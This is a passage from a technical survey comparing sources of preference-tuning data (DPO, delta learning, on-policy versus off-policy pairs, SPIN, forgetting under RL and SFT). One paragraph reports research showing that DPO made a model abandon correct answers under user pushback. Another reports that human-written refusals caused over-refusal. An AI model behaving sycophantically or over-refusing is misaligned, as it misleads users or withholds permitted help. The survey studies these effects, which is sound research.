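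Geng and colleagues then trained the student on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the average rating gap between paired responses up to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until the model writing them was about as good as the student, and added little after that. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the model writing the responses was stronger than the student.

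Two of the pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse, so a positive difference between the chosen and rejected responses is evidently not always enough. Both responses lost probability during this training. The researchers suspect that when both are far better than the student's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one teaches the student to avoid good answers.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

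Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting points into two classes. Each classifier is represented by an arrow in a space with d dimensions, and it labels a point according to which side of the plane perpendicular to the arrow the point is on. The true labels come from an ideal arrow. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, a classifier's error rate is its angle to the ideal arrow divided by 180°. Classifiers that are 80%, 70% and 60% accurate are therefore 36°, 54° and 72° from the ideal arrow, respectively.

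Suppose the student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. For each point, training makes the better teacher's label more likely and the worse teacher's label less likely. Where the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, the update points along the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length one. Its overlap with the ideal arrow is:

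cos 54° − cos 72° ≈ 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28

This is positive, so part of the update points the right way even though both teachers are worse than the student.

The rest of the update is noise from the teachers' mistakes. This noise does the most harm when it lines up with the student's own mistakes, which rarely happens because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs improve the student, provided training stops before the noise outweighs the gain.

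The proof's assumption of randomness is doubtful for language models, because a large and a small model from the same family differ in regular ways, some of them unrelated to quality. The proof shows that learning from weak teachers is possible, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular pair of models differs in the right way.

### What Olmo 3's developers found

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, gives the most thorough public account of this recipe in use. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the developers made 200,000 pairs, each with a chosen response from Qwen 3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B. A development model with 7 billion parameters averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the chosen responses reduced this to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. However, DPO lowered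 the score for following precise instructions from 79.7 to 75.2.

Qwen 3 32B averages 83.2 on the same tests, so weak teachers don't explain the result. The developers guess that their SFT data already contained better reasoning examples, which left little to gain from imitation. Training with DPO on the contrast within each pair still helped.

Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly, uses more mixed data. It combines pairs from the same two Qwen models, pairs drawn from a larger pool of models and judged by GPT-4.1, and some longer conversations. The developers compared these types of data on another 7B development model.

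| Preference data | Average of 9 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer writers and a newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pairs | 60.4 |

Using better models to write the responses and a better judge brought no improvement until the developers deliberately made the rejected responses worse. The developers think the newer models were all so good that the chosen and rejected responses no longer differed meaningfully.

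This supports the view that contrast matters, but neither set of experiments included pairs sampled from Olmo itself, so they can't show that contrast matters more than on-policy sampling. Not all open models use this recipe. According to *Olmo 3*, most recent open reasoning models had no preference tuning stage, though SmolLM3 did.

### The case for the chosen response

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from the same Tülu 3 8B SFT model and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They collected five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the SFT model on different combinations of these responses.

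| Chosen response | Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | No preference tuning | 12.7% | 76.8% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 79.3% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 78.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 79.5% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 80.4% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 80.8% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 79.0% |

Improving the chosen response raised the win rate by nearly 11 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of less than three. But a better chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the effect of quality from that of the gap. Better chosen responses added 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons that held the gap roughly constant. A wider gap added only 0.8 and 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

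They also derived the distribution that minimizes the DPO loss if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. Writing p⁺(y|x) for how often a response appears among the chosen ones and p⁻(y|x) for how often it appears among the rejected ones, the ideal model is:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · (p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x))^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected responses, this reduces to p⁺, so the trained model's responses have the same distribution as the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve.

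Developers normally use a much smaller β, though, which makes the formula fit delta learning better. Suppose 50% of the reference model's answers contain a table, as do 50% of the rejected responses and 60% of the chosen ones. With β at 1, the ideal model uses tables 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and the ideal model uses tables 98% of the time. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the formula predicts the same kind of overshoot seen in the runaway headings.

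Another of their theorems concerns a variant of online DPO in which a strong outside source writes the chosen responses in advance and the current model keeps generating new rejected ones. In online DPO as usually described, the current model generates both. When β is small, each pair has a weight of about one half. The push against the rejected responses then averages out to almost nothing, because pushing down every response in proportion to how often the model writes it leaves the probabilities unchanged. This leaves SFT on the chosen responses, plus a mild KL penalty.

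The experimental results were consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, this kind of online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, and plain SFT on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%.

The theorem is consistent with the cases where SFT hurt and DPO helped. In those experiments, a fixed, weaker model wrote the rejected responses, so the effect of training against them did not average out to zero.

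### Where the two papers conflict

Both papers find that some contrast between the chosen and rejected responses is necessary, and that increasing it beyond a certain point adds little. They disagree about how much the quality of the chosen response matters. Geng and colleagues find that improving it hardly helps once the model that writes it is as good as the student, whereas Pan and colleagues find that improving it continues to help and matters more than the contrast.

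The choice of benchmarks explains part of this. Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Improving the chosen responses added 8.7 points there but only 0.7 on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues averaged scores from eleven tests, including AlpacaEval, so an effect mostly confined to chat would barely change their average.

The size of the gaps may explain more. Geng and colleagues' curve is steep only for small gaps, and the gaps in all of Pan and colleagues' datasets could be large enough to fall on the flat part. This is hard to check because the two groups scored quality on different scales.

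The papers' results also differ less than their conclusions. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, even the low-quality chosen responses doubled the student's win rate. The student trained to prefer Qwen 3B's responses over Qwen 1.5B's scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval, about the same as Pan and colleagues' best combination, though it used over six times as many prompts.

Even allowing for the different settings, a student can become better than the chosen responses it learns from. Pan and colleagues write that it would be unreasonable to expect a model to produce much better responses than the chosen ones after DPO, but a student that was already better than Qwen 2.5 1.5B at GSM8K improved further by learning to prefer Qwen's responses. Good chosen responses are still valuable, especially for chat.

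The source of the data can still matter when the chosen responses are good. Pan and colleagues also report that, with high-quality chosen responses, mixing in 10% on-policy data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a bigger gain than they got from widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses. With low-quality chosen responses, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

### What the two responses differ in

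The obvious difference between a good and a bad response to a math problem is that the good one is right. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference matters. The researchers had a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model attempt 3,500 problems several times, built a set of pairs for each combination of right and wrong answers, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron on each set. Before this training, the 8B model scored about 71.1% on math tests. Preferring right answers over wrong ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and preferring one wrong answer over another gave the worst, 71.9%. Every set improved the score, including the one that preferred wrong answers over right ones.

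Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning. They had an AI judge rate features such as whether each step follows from the last, and found that training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in ratings could match or beat training on all 16,500.

But delta learning doesn't easily explain the gain from wrong-over-right pairs either, because reversed pairs made a model slightly worse in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Some of the improvement may come from something all four datasets had in common.

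A difference in length can be detected without a judge, and larger models tend to write more. In a fifth of Olmo 3's Qwen pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The gap was almost as large in the GPT-judged pairs. For chat prompts and longer conversations, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. *Olmo 3* reports that this lowered math scores after DPO but led to a better model after subsequent reinforcement learning.

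*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi et al., 2026) measured such differences in several datasets built on the same prompts.

| Writers of the responses | Chosen response longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, with an AI judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen 3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |

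The OLMo 2 pair shows no length bias, but formatting can show which model wrote a response as well as length can. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on eleven formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, in answers to GSM8K problems. It ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one OLMo 2 pair, and every time for another pair of models. Linear separability is the ease with which a simple classifier can tell chosen from rejected responses, and the second pair is an extreme case of it.

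Their explanation is a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share p of its responses and the smaller model in a share q, independently of each other. Someone who looked only at bullet points, and guessed when both responses or neither had them, would pick the chosen response with this accuracy:

1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If p is 80% and q is 30%, that is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce the bias. With a varied pool of models, the same model sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so habits unrelated to quality tend to cancel out.

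Curci and colleagues argue that students trained on a single pair of writers learn these shortcuts. The SFT version of OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points on average from the pool-and-judge data, but lost 0.1 points when trained on pairs from just two models. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that pairs preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over the 1.5B model's worked as well as judged data for OLMo 2 7B. The two studies used students of different sizes and different writers, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

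Curci and colleagues also didn't remove the stylistic differences and train again, so the evidence that style caused the failure is indirect. Drawing pairs from nine models without a judge improved the average result for three of four students, but it still fell well short of the judged data.

The two models that write a preference pair can also differ in ways that no single pair of responses reveals. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for example by asking "Are you sure?". Olmo 3 7B did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Training on only the pairs with a chosen response from Qwen 3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B gave 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels gave 0.6%. Qwen 3 32B abandons correct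 answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B.

The researchers also trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The log of the ratio between the two writers' rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the 15 models' rates.

The Olmo 3 Instruct dataset looks harmless. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in which the user corrects a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gives in. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce the problem.

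SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, so most of DPO's effect came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. But the responses differed in this habit because of who wrote them, so it is hard to treat contrast and source as rival explanations. GPT-judged pairs from many models also had less than half the effect of the full dataset. Preference pairs might pass on a value gap, a difference in the values the two writers' responses express, in the same way.

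Contrastive revision, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to directly control how the two responses in a pair differ. A model improves a response with as few changes as possible. The edited version becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. Most of the length, layout and tone should then be the same in both, and features that the edit leaves unchanged can't distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. *Olmo 3* cites this work in support of high-contrast pairs, although contrastive revision produces a narrow contrast rather than a large one.

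The method has two likely weaknesses. The same editor shapes every chosen response, so its habits can still enter the data. Minimal edits may also produce pairs that are similar in the way that caused likelihood displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Similar wording was not the cause there, though, so a small edit that clearly changes the meaning may be safe.

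## The case that the best source depends on the model and the task

Tang and colleagues got better results from online training than from training on a fixed dataset, while Geng and colleagues improved a model using preference pairs written by two smaller models. These results can both be right if the best source of data depends on the task and on what the model can already do.

### Math and coding versus open-ended writing

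In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi tested the effect of the task. They used ordinary DPO to tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. Their off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback's pool of 17 models. For the on-policy pairs, each model answered the same prompts itself.

They then had GPT-4o mini sort AlpacaEval's 805 instructions into 16 categories, and compared the results on four of them. On-policy pairs gave the Llama model a higher length-controlled win rate than off-policy pairs on math (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), but a lower one on creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). The advantage of on-policy pairs didn't grow with the length of the answers, so length probably doesn't explain the pattern.

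A plausible reason is that a request for a story has many good answers, and 17 models will produce a wider range of them than one model. A math problem usually has one right answer, and a model may learn most from comparing its own correct and incorrect attempts.

But these gaps could be due to chance, because the 805 prompts are split among 16 categories, about 50 each on average. With 50 prompts and a win rate of 30%, the margin of error on a single score is about 13 points. Comparing two models on the same prompts reduces the error, because a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. But even with 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the margin on the difference would be about nine points, larger than any of the four gaps. Also, the "math" score measures which of two answers GPT-4 Turbo prefers, not whether the answer is right.

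Li and Khashabi predicted that on-policy data would work better than off-policy data on objective tasks and that the two would differ little on open-ended ones. Their results fit that prediction, but don't establish the stronger claim that off-policy pairs are better for creative writing.

### Mixing the two sources

Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the two sources nearly tied. Drawing responses from both with equal probability did better than using either alone, with the same number of pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates for training on UltraFeedback and on HelpSteer2, a smaller preference dataset. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, adds a KL penalty to off-policy DPO.

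| Training | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 24.4% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Off-policy pairs | 27.9% | 24.8% | 14.2% | 14.7% |
| On-policy pairs | 27.3% | 25.1% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| HyPO | 27.9% | 27.2% | 18.1% | 18.2% |
| Equal mix | 29.4% | 29.1% | 20.6% | 21.1% |

The mix's 1.5-point lead in the first column could easily be chance, but it scored highest in all four columns, and each time it also had the highest average on eight other benchmarks. Li and Khashabi report that the mix beat the pure sources by an average of 6.03 points, but that figure matches the average for the Tülu runs alone. The average for the Llama runs is about 3.0 points.

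Variety alone doesn't seem to explain why mixing helps. When Li and Khashabi made Llama's own responses more varied, by sampling at a higher temperature (which makes word choice more random) or by asking for a different answer each time, both the responses and the trained model got worse. When they selected subsets of UltraFeedback, keeping the pairs with the highest total reward generally worked better than keeping those with the largest reward gap or those the model was most likely to have written. This fits Pan and colleagues' emphasis on good responses better than it fits delta learning. Mixing only the best 40% of UltraFeedback with on-policy data improved the result further.

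### Two rounds of training on three models

To study differences between models, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, ran two rounds of DPO with every combination of on-policy and off-policy data. Off-policy rounds used response pairs from UltraFeedback, while in on-policy rounds the current model wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labeled all the pairs.

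The three models had different histories. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already gone through RLHF. Zephyr 7B had only had SFT, on a set of chatbot dialogues called UltraChat. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, was a base model that the researchers fine-tuned on UltraChat themselves. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| First round | Second round | Llama 3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
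| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 did better with its own responses in every comparison. Zephyr did better with other models' responses at first, but after a round of training on those, its own became much more useful. Training on off-policy data and then on-policy data gave 33.3%, while the reverse order gave 22.2%. Phi-2 always did slightly better with off-policy pairs, but its scores are so low and close together that sampling error could account for most of the differences.

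The Llama results are hard to reconcile with those in *SIMPLEMIX*. On-policy pairs beat UltraFeedback pairs by 6.3 points in Sun and colleagues' study, but trailed them by 0.6 points with the closely related Llama 3.1 in *SIMPLEMIX*. The two studies used different judges. Li and Khashabi also set DPO's β to 0.1, while Sun and colleagues used 0.01, which penalizes drift from the starting model less. So the better source may depend on training settings as well as on the model and the task.

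### The alignment stage assumption

Sun and colleagues explain their results by dividing preference tuning into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and needs diverse pairs to learn more. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it has roughly learned those preferences and benefits more from high-quality responses. On this account, Llama 3 was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second during its off-policy round.

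One experiment trained Zephyr on new pairs in which Llama 3 had written both responses, to separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of who wrote the responses. The new pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but they all came from a single model. GPT-4 Turbo also preferred Llama 3's responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones about 59% of the time, after correcting for length.

In a first round of training, the Llama-written pairs brought Zephyr to 13.5%, almost exactly what its own responses achieved. In a second round, after UltraFeedback, they raised it from 20.8% to 29.3%, compared with 33.3% for its own responses and 23.8% for more UltraFeedback. The paper's best evidence is this finding that pairs from an outside model had much the same effect as on-policy ones. It suggests that much of the difference between on-policy and off-policy pairs comes from properties of the responses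 other than whether the model being trained wrote them.

It is weaker evidence for the two stages. The second off-policy round appears to have reused the UltraFeedback pairs from the first, so they may have helped less simply because Zephyr had already trained on them. The researchers also measured "diversity" as the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives to the chosen and rejected responses, which is arguably closer to contrast within a pair than to variety across the dataset.

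They also offer a way to tell which stage a model is in before training it, the boundary measurement algorithm:

1. Take a sample of prompts (they used 2,000). For each one, collect two responses from the current model and two from the off-policy dataset.
2. Have the preference model compare each of the model's responses with each of the dataset's, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
3. Count the wins for each side.
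4. If the dataset wins more often, the model is in the injection stage and should train on the dataset. Otherwise, it is in the fine-tuning stage and should train on its own responses.

The theory behind this starts from an ideal distribution of text, π_G, whose probabilities reproduce the judge's preferences:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(log π_G(y₁|x) − log π_G(y₂|x))

Good training responses should come from a source close to π_G. Nobody can compute π_G directly, so Sun and colleagues check how often each source would rank two responses the way the judge does. They assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's, which was true in 84% to 97% of comparisons for the models they trained. Under this assumption, a source agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers that source's response, so they only need to count how often each source's response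 wins.

### Do the stages explain anything?

Sun and colleagues tested the algorithm with DPO on five models, each from three starting points, and it picked the better source in 14 of the 15 cases. They also tested it with SLiC-HF, another preference-tuning method, where its biggest failure was on Llama 3. The algorithm recommended an on-policy round, and the model's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

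But a much cruder rule, using Llama 3's own responses for Llama 3 and off-policy pairs for every other model, also gets 14 out of 15 right with DPO. That rule relies on hindsight, which the algorithm doesn't need, but it shows that few of the results test whether models move between stages. Zephyr was the only model for which the better source changed. The algorithm correctly predicted that Zephyr's own responses would be better after an off-policy round, but wrongly predicted the same after an on-policy round.

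Sun and colleagues attribute that failure to the low quality of Zephyr's responses. PairRM ranked them above the off-policy ones 58% of the time, but in a separate comparison that corrected for length, they won only 46% of the time. If that explanation is right, the algorithm failed because PairRM was a poor judge of quality, and the simpler rule of training on whichever source has the better responses would be enough.

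The algorithm never measures diversity, which supports the same conclusion. A "stage" isn't really a property of the model either. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same model can be in both stages at once if the developer considers two different datasets or judges. The stages are therefore mostly new labels for the results.

They don't account for the effect of order, but coverage might. Zephyr's answers were very short at the start, about 800 characters on average, and its own samples may have contained few good answers for PairRM to pick. After training on UltraFeedback, its answers averaged about 1,900 characters, and sampling from the new model could build on what it had learned.

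### Better responses versus familiar ones

If quality matters so much, developers could just use the best outside model they can find. The drawback is distribution shift, meaning that the responses are unlike anything the trained model would write. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, measured both sides of this trade-off. (They are a different team from the one behind *More is Less*.)

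They measured quality with a reward model and familiarity with a "consistency weight":

w(x, y) = exp( average over tokens of log( π(yₜ) / Σᵥ π(v)² ) )

Here π(yₜ) is the probability the model gives to the response's next token, and the sum runs over every token v it could have chosen. The sum is the average probability the model gives to a token it samples itself. If it gives three possible tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, the sum is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. A response that uses the first token scores 0.60 / 0.46 = 1.30 at that position, and one that uses the third scores 0.22. A model's own responses usually average above 0.9, and other models' responses below about 0.6.

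InCo-DPO is designed to get most of the quality while losing little familiarity. A stronger model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, writes the first two to eight tokens of a response, and the model being trained writes the rest. This is repeated to produce five responses per prompt, and the reward model picks the best and worst. In one of the paper's examples, a model declined to describe a specific event when it wrote the whole response itself, but gave a detailed account when its answer had to begin "A few years ago". The reward model scored the second answer higher, but that doesn't show that the event happened.

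Wang and colleagues also tried having the model rewrite Qwen's full response in its own words. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Source of both responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% |
| Qwen, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% |
| Gemma, continuing Qwen's opening | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% |

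The rewritten responses scored as well as Qwen's originals but were more familiar to Gemma, and training on them worked better than training on the originals. The continued responses were about as familiar to Gemma as its own but scored higher, and training on them also worked better than training on Gemma's own. Both familiarity and score therefore seem to matter. The size of InCo-DPO's lead is less certain, because Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own method but used another team's recommended settings for the on-policy runs.

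Which source works better depends on the model. For a Mistral 7B model tuned only with SFT, pairs from Qwen clearly beat on-policy pairs, much as outside pairs did for Zephyr, which is also a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, on-policy pairs won, but only by 48.1% to 46.9%. Their advantage for the same Llama model was about five times as large in Sun and colleagues' experiments, where the outside responses came from UltraFeedback's older and weaker models. The studies differ in other ways, but these results are what we would expect if better outside responses can make up for most of the disadvantage of being unfamiliar to the model.

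By contrast, *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B on its own responses and then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B. The gains shrank to 1.7 points at most, and were often zero or slightly negative. The paper concludes that the source of the data matters, not its quality. That seems too strong, since a model a third of the size may well have written worse responses. But the result does show that preference pairs from another model aren't automatically useful, even when that model learns well from them itself.

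### Responses written by people

Nearly all of this evidence concerns machine-written text. The best-known method said to use human answers is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024). It needs only an SFT dataset and no judge. The model answers the dataset's prompts, and each preference pair has the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's as rejected. Training uses essentially the DPO loss, with the previous round's model as the reference. The new model then writes the next set of rejected answers, and the process repeats.

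Chen and colleagues proved that the process settles only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the dataset's. At that point, chosen and rejected responses are indistinguishable on average, so the pushes toward one and away from the other cancel. The dataset therefore limits how good the model can get.

They started from the same SFT version of Zephyr that Sun and colleagues later used. Four rounds of training raised its average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, while further SFT on the original data added less than a point. The first round roughly matched DPO training on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and the second beat it.

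ChatGPT wrote the target answers in SPIN, though Chen and colleagues repeatedly describe them as human. The answers came from UltraChat, and according to *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), which introduced that dataset, one copy of ChatGPT played the user and another wrote the replies. The example in the SPIN paper also reads like a chatbot's work, since the "human" answer to a question about commuting in Southampton begins "I don't have access to current data." SPIN is therefore good evidence for mixed-source pairs in which a stronger model wrote the chosen responses, but it is no evidence about human writing.

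Some preference datasets pair two human-written responses, and *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of preference pairs, lists one among the common types. But direct comparisons of human and machine writers are very rare, and none of those described here tests general task performance with the judge and the algorithm held fixed.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of chosen responses for safety training a small language model. Some were refusals written by humans, and others were refusals the model itself wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse. The rejected response was the model's usual answer. The report says that the human refusals were very improbable under the model, and that training on them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. The model's own refusals had neither effect. In Yan and colleagues' math experiment, human-written reference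 solutions also did worse as chosen responses than the models' own solutions, at least when the rejected responses were on-policy.

In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers written entirely by people, from Reddit and StackExchange, with users' votes as the preferences. They measured how closely Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct came to resemble human writers, not how useful their answers were. DPO made both models better at predicting which answers people prefer, but it lowered the probability they gave to unseen human answers.

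DPO shifts a model toward the answers that people vote for, and most human answers aren't the winning ones. If a model already writes like people in general, DPO therefore makes its writing less typical. When Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on human answers, DPO on pairs from the same pool made the models' writing less human in all four combinations of model and dataset. When they started from the original models, DPO made the writing more human in three of the four, because those models still had something to learn from the human text itself.

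They also ran effectively a single round of SPIN with real human answers, marking each one as preferred over the model's own. The effects were small or inconsistent. On Reddit questions, the answers stayed close to the original model's in length and variety, while on StackExchange they became shorter than people's. Plain SFT on the human answers made the models' writing much more human. A single round isn't a fair test of a method designed for several, but nobody seems to have run the full version on human-written text.

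## Forgetting and generalization to unfamiliar inputs

Fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If training on a model's own responses prevents this, developers have a reason to prefer on-policy data even when data from another source gives the same score on the new task. They also want new skills to carry over to inputs unlike the training data.

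Most of the evidence comes from experiments that compare SFT, usually on another model's responses, with reinforcement learning (RL) on the model's own. Only a few of these experiments use preference pairs.

### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence between two models depends on whose responses it averages over. Forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over the responses of π*, the ideal model for a task, and is large when the trained model π gives little probability to something the ideal model would write. SFT minimizes forward KL if its examples come from the ideal model. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), averages over the trained model's own responses and is large when it writes things the ideal model wouldn't. Maximizing the RLHF objective, with its KL penalty, is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL.

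Suppose the ideal model gives two good answers 49.5% each and a bad answer 1%. Neither of these trained models matches it:

| Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favors the first model, which covers both good answers but often gives the bad one, while reverse KL favors the second, which almost never gives one of the good answers. Researchers call such probability peaks "modes", and describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking.

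This suggests that RL should forget more than SFT, because a mode-seeking method could abandon old modes for a new one. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026; not the SPIN team) used a simulation to show why the opposite can happen. Their target was a curve with two humps, an old one for prior knowledge and a new one for the task. They measured forgetting as lost overlap with the old hump, on a scale from 0 to 1.

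When the simulated model had only one hump, forward KL caused less forgetting than reverse KL, in line with the usual intuition. By the time the model had learned the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old hump under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. But a real language model already has many modes. In a second simulation, the model started with two humps, one roughly in the right place and one well short of the new target. Reverse KL moved the second hump to the new target and left the first largely unchanged. Forward KL, which was trained only on samples from the new hump, stretched the second hump and drew probability away from the first, losing 0.12 of the overlap. When the new target was further away, however, reverse KL caused forgetting too.

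### Why on-policy training moves a model less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain the difference by how far each method moves the model. Many tasks have more than one acceptable answer. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers the other 60%. If training keeps only its correct samples, the model moves toward giving the two correct answers 75% and 25% of the time. The KL divergence of that result from the starting model is log(1/0.4), or 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. A teacher that always gives the second answer also provides only correct training data, but copying it produces a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

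Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model, under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. They also tested this by training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT responses for math, and GPT-4o wrote them for chemistry. For the language tasks, RL used GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average.

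The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. RL improved performance on the new task while barely changing scores on unrelated benchmarks. SFT lowered those scores, most sharply after math training. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't prevent it.

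To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a small network that they could train hundreds of times. It first learned to classify images of digits and clothing. They then fine-tuned it only on telling even digits from odd ones, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Forgetting on the clothing images closely followed KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the *new* task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, compared with 58% for the best measure of how much the weights had changed. In the language model experiments, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

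Two more tests support the claim that forgetting depends more on the output distribution a model ends up with than on the algorithm used to train it. In the small network, SFT caused less forgetting than RL when its labels were chosen to be as close as possible to the starting model's own predictions. SFT on responses from a model already trained with RL matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting earlier abilities.

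RL also differs from SFT in that it pushes down wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of the responses | Imitates correct answers only | Also pushes down wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

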